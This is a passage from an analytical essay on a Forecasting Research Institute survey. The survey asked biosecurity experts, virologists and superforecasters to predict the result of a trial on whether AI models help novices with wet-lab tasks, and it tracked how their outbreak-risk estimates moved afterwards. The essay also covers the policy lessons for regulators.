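The best evidence on how informed readers reacted comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey covered 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). All 77 made predictions before they knew the trial's result, and 65 answered again three months later, after learning it.

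Most forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without models and 40% with them, compared with 8% and 16% for the superforecasters. But the virologists' forecasts implied that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' implied that it would double. The superforecasters were better at predicting how hard the tasks were, which isn't the same as predicting uplift, and the groups were too small to rank with confidence.

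The institute also asked participants to estimate the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. It defined a major outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That modest response seems about right. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that models make no difference or that they double the success rate. The trial's nine successes, split four to five, are about 2.5 times as likely if models make no difference as if they double the rate. The reader should therefore lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to just under 30%. That is a real change, but it leaves too much doubt to treat the null result as proof that models don't help.

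The forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. However, the forecasters had seen each other's predictions as well as the trial's result, and people often move towards a group's view without learning anything else. The survey can't show how much of the agreement came from the trial.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The forecasters were asked what would happen if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median forecast was a 7% success rate for people with models, and half of the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. But only four of the 77 people with 2025 models succeeded, so even the true rate for those models could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

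The survey shows that a study with some industry funding can change expert opinion. It didn't test whether the source of the money affected anyone's judgement, and the institute's post about the survey doesn't mention the trial's funders. In a future survey, the institute could tell a random half of the forecasters who paid for the trial and see whether those forecasters change their estimates less than the others.

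The trial's effect on legislators and regulators is harder to trace. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists had not agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology, and that policymakers were "unprepared" for the threats. Officials who wait for a consensus may wait a long time, and they are as likely as anyone to judge a study by whether they like its conclusion.

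Officials could reduce that risk by committing themselves before they see a result, as the forecasters did. The institute asked its forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A regulator could announce, before a trial began, what level of uplift would lead it to require stronger safeguards. The regulator would then find it harder to dismiss an alarming result as hype.
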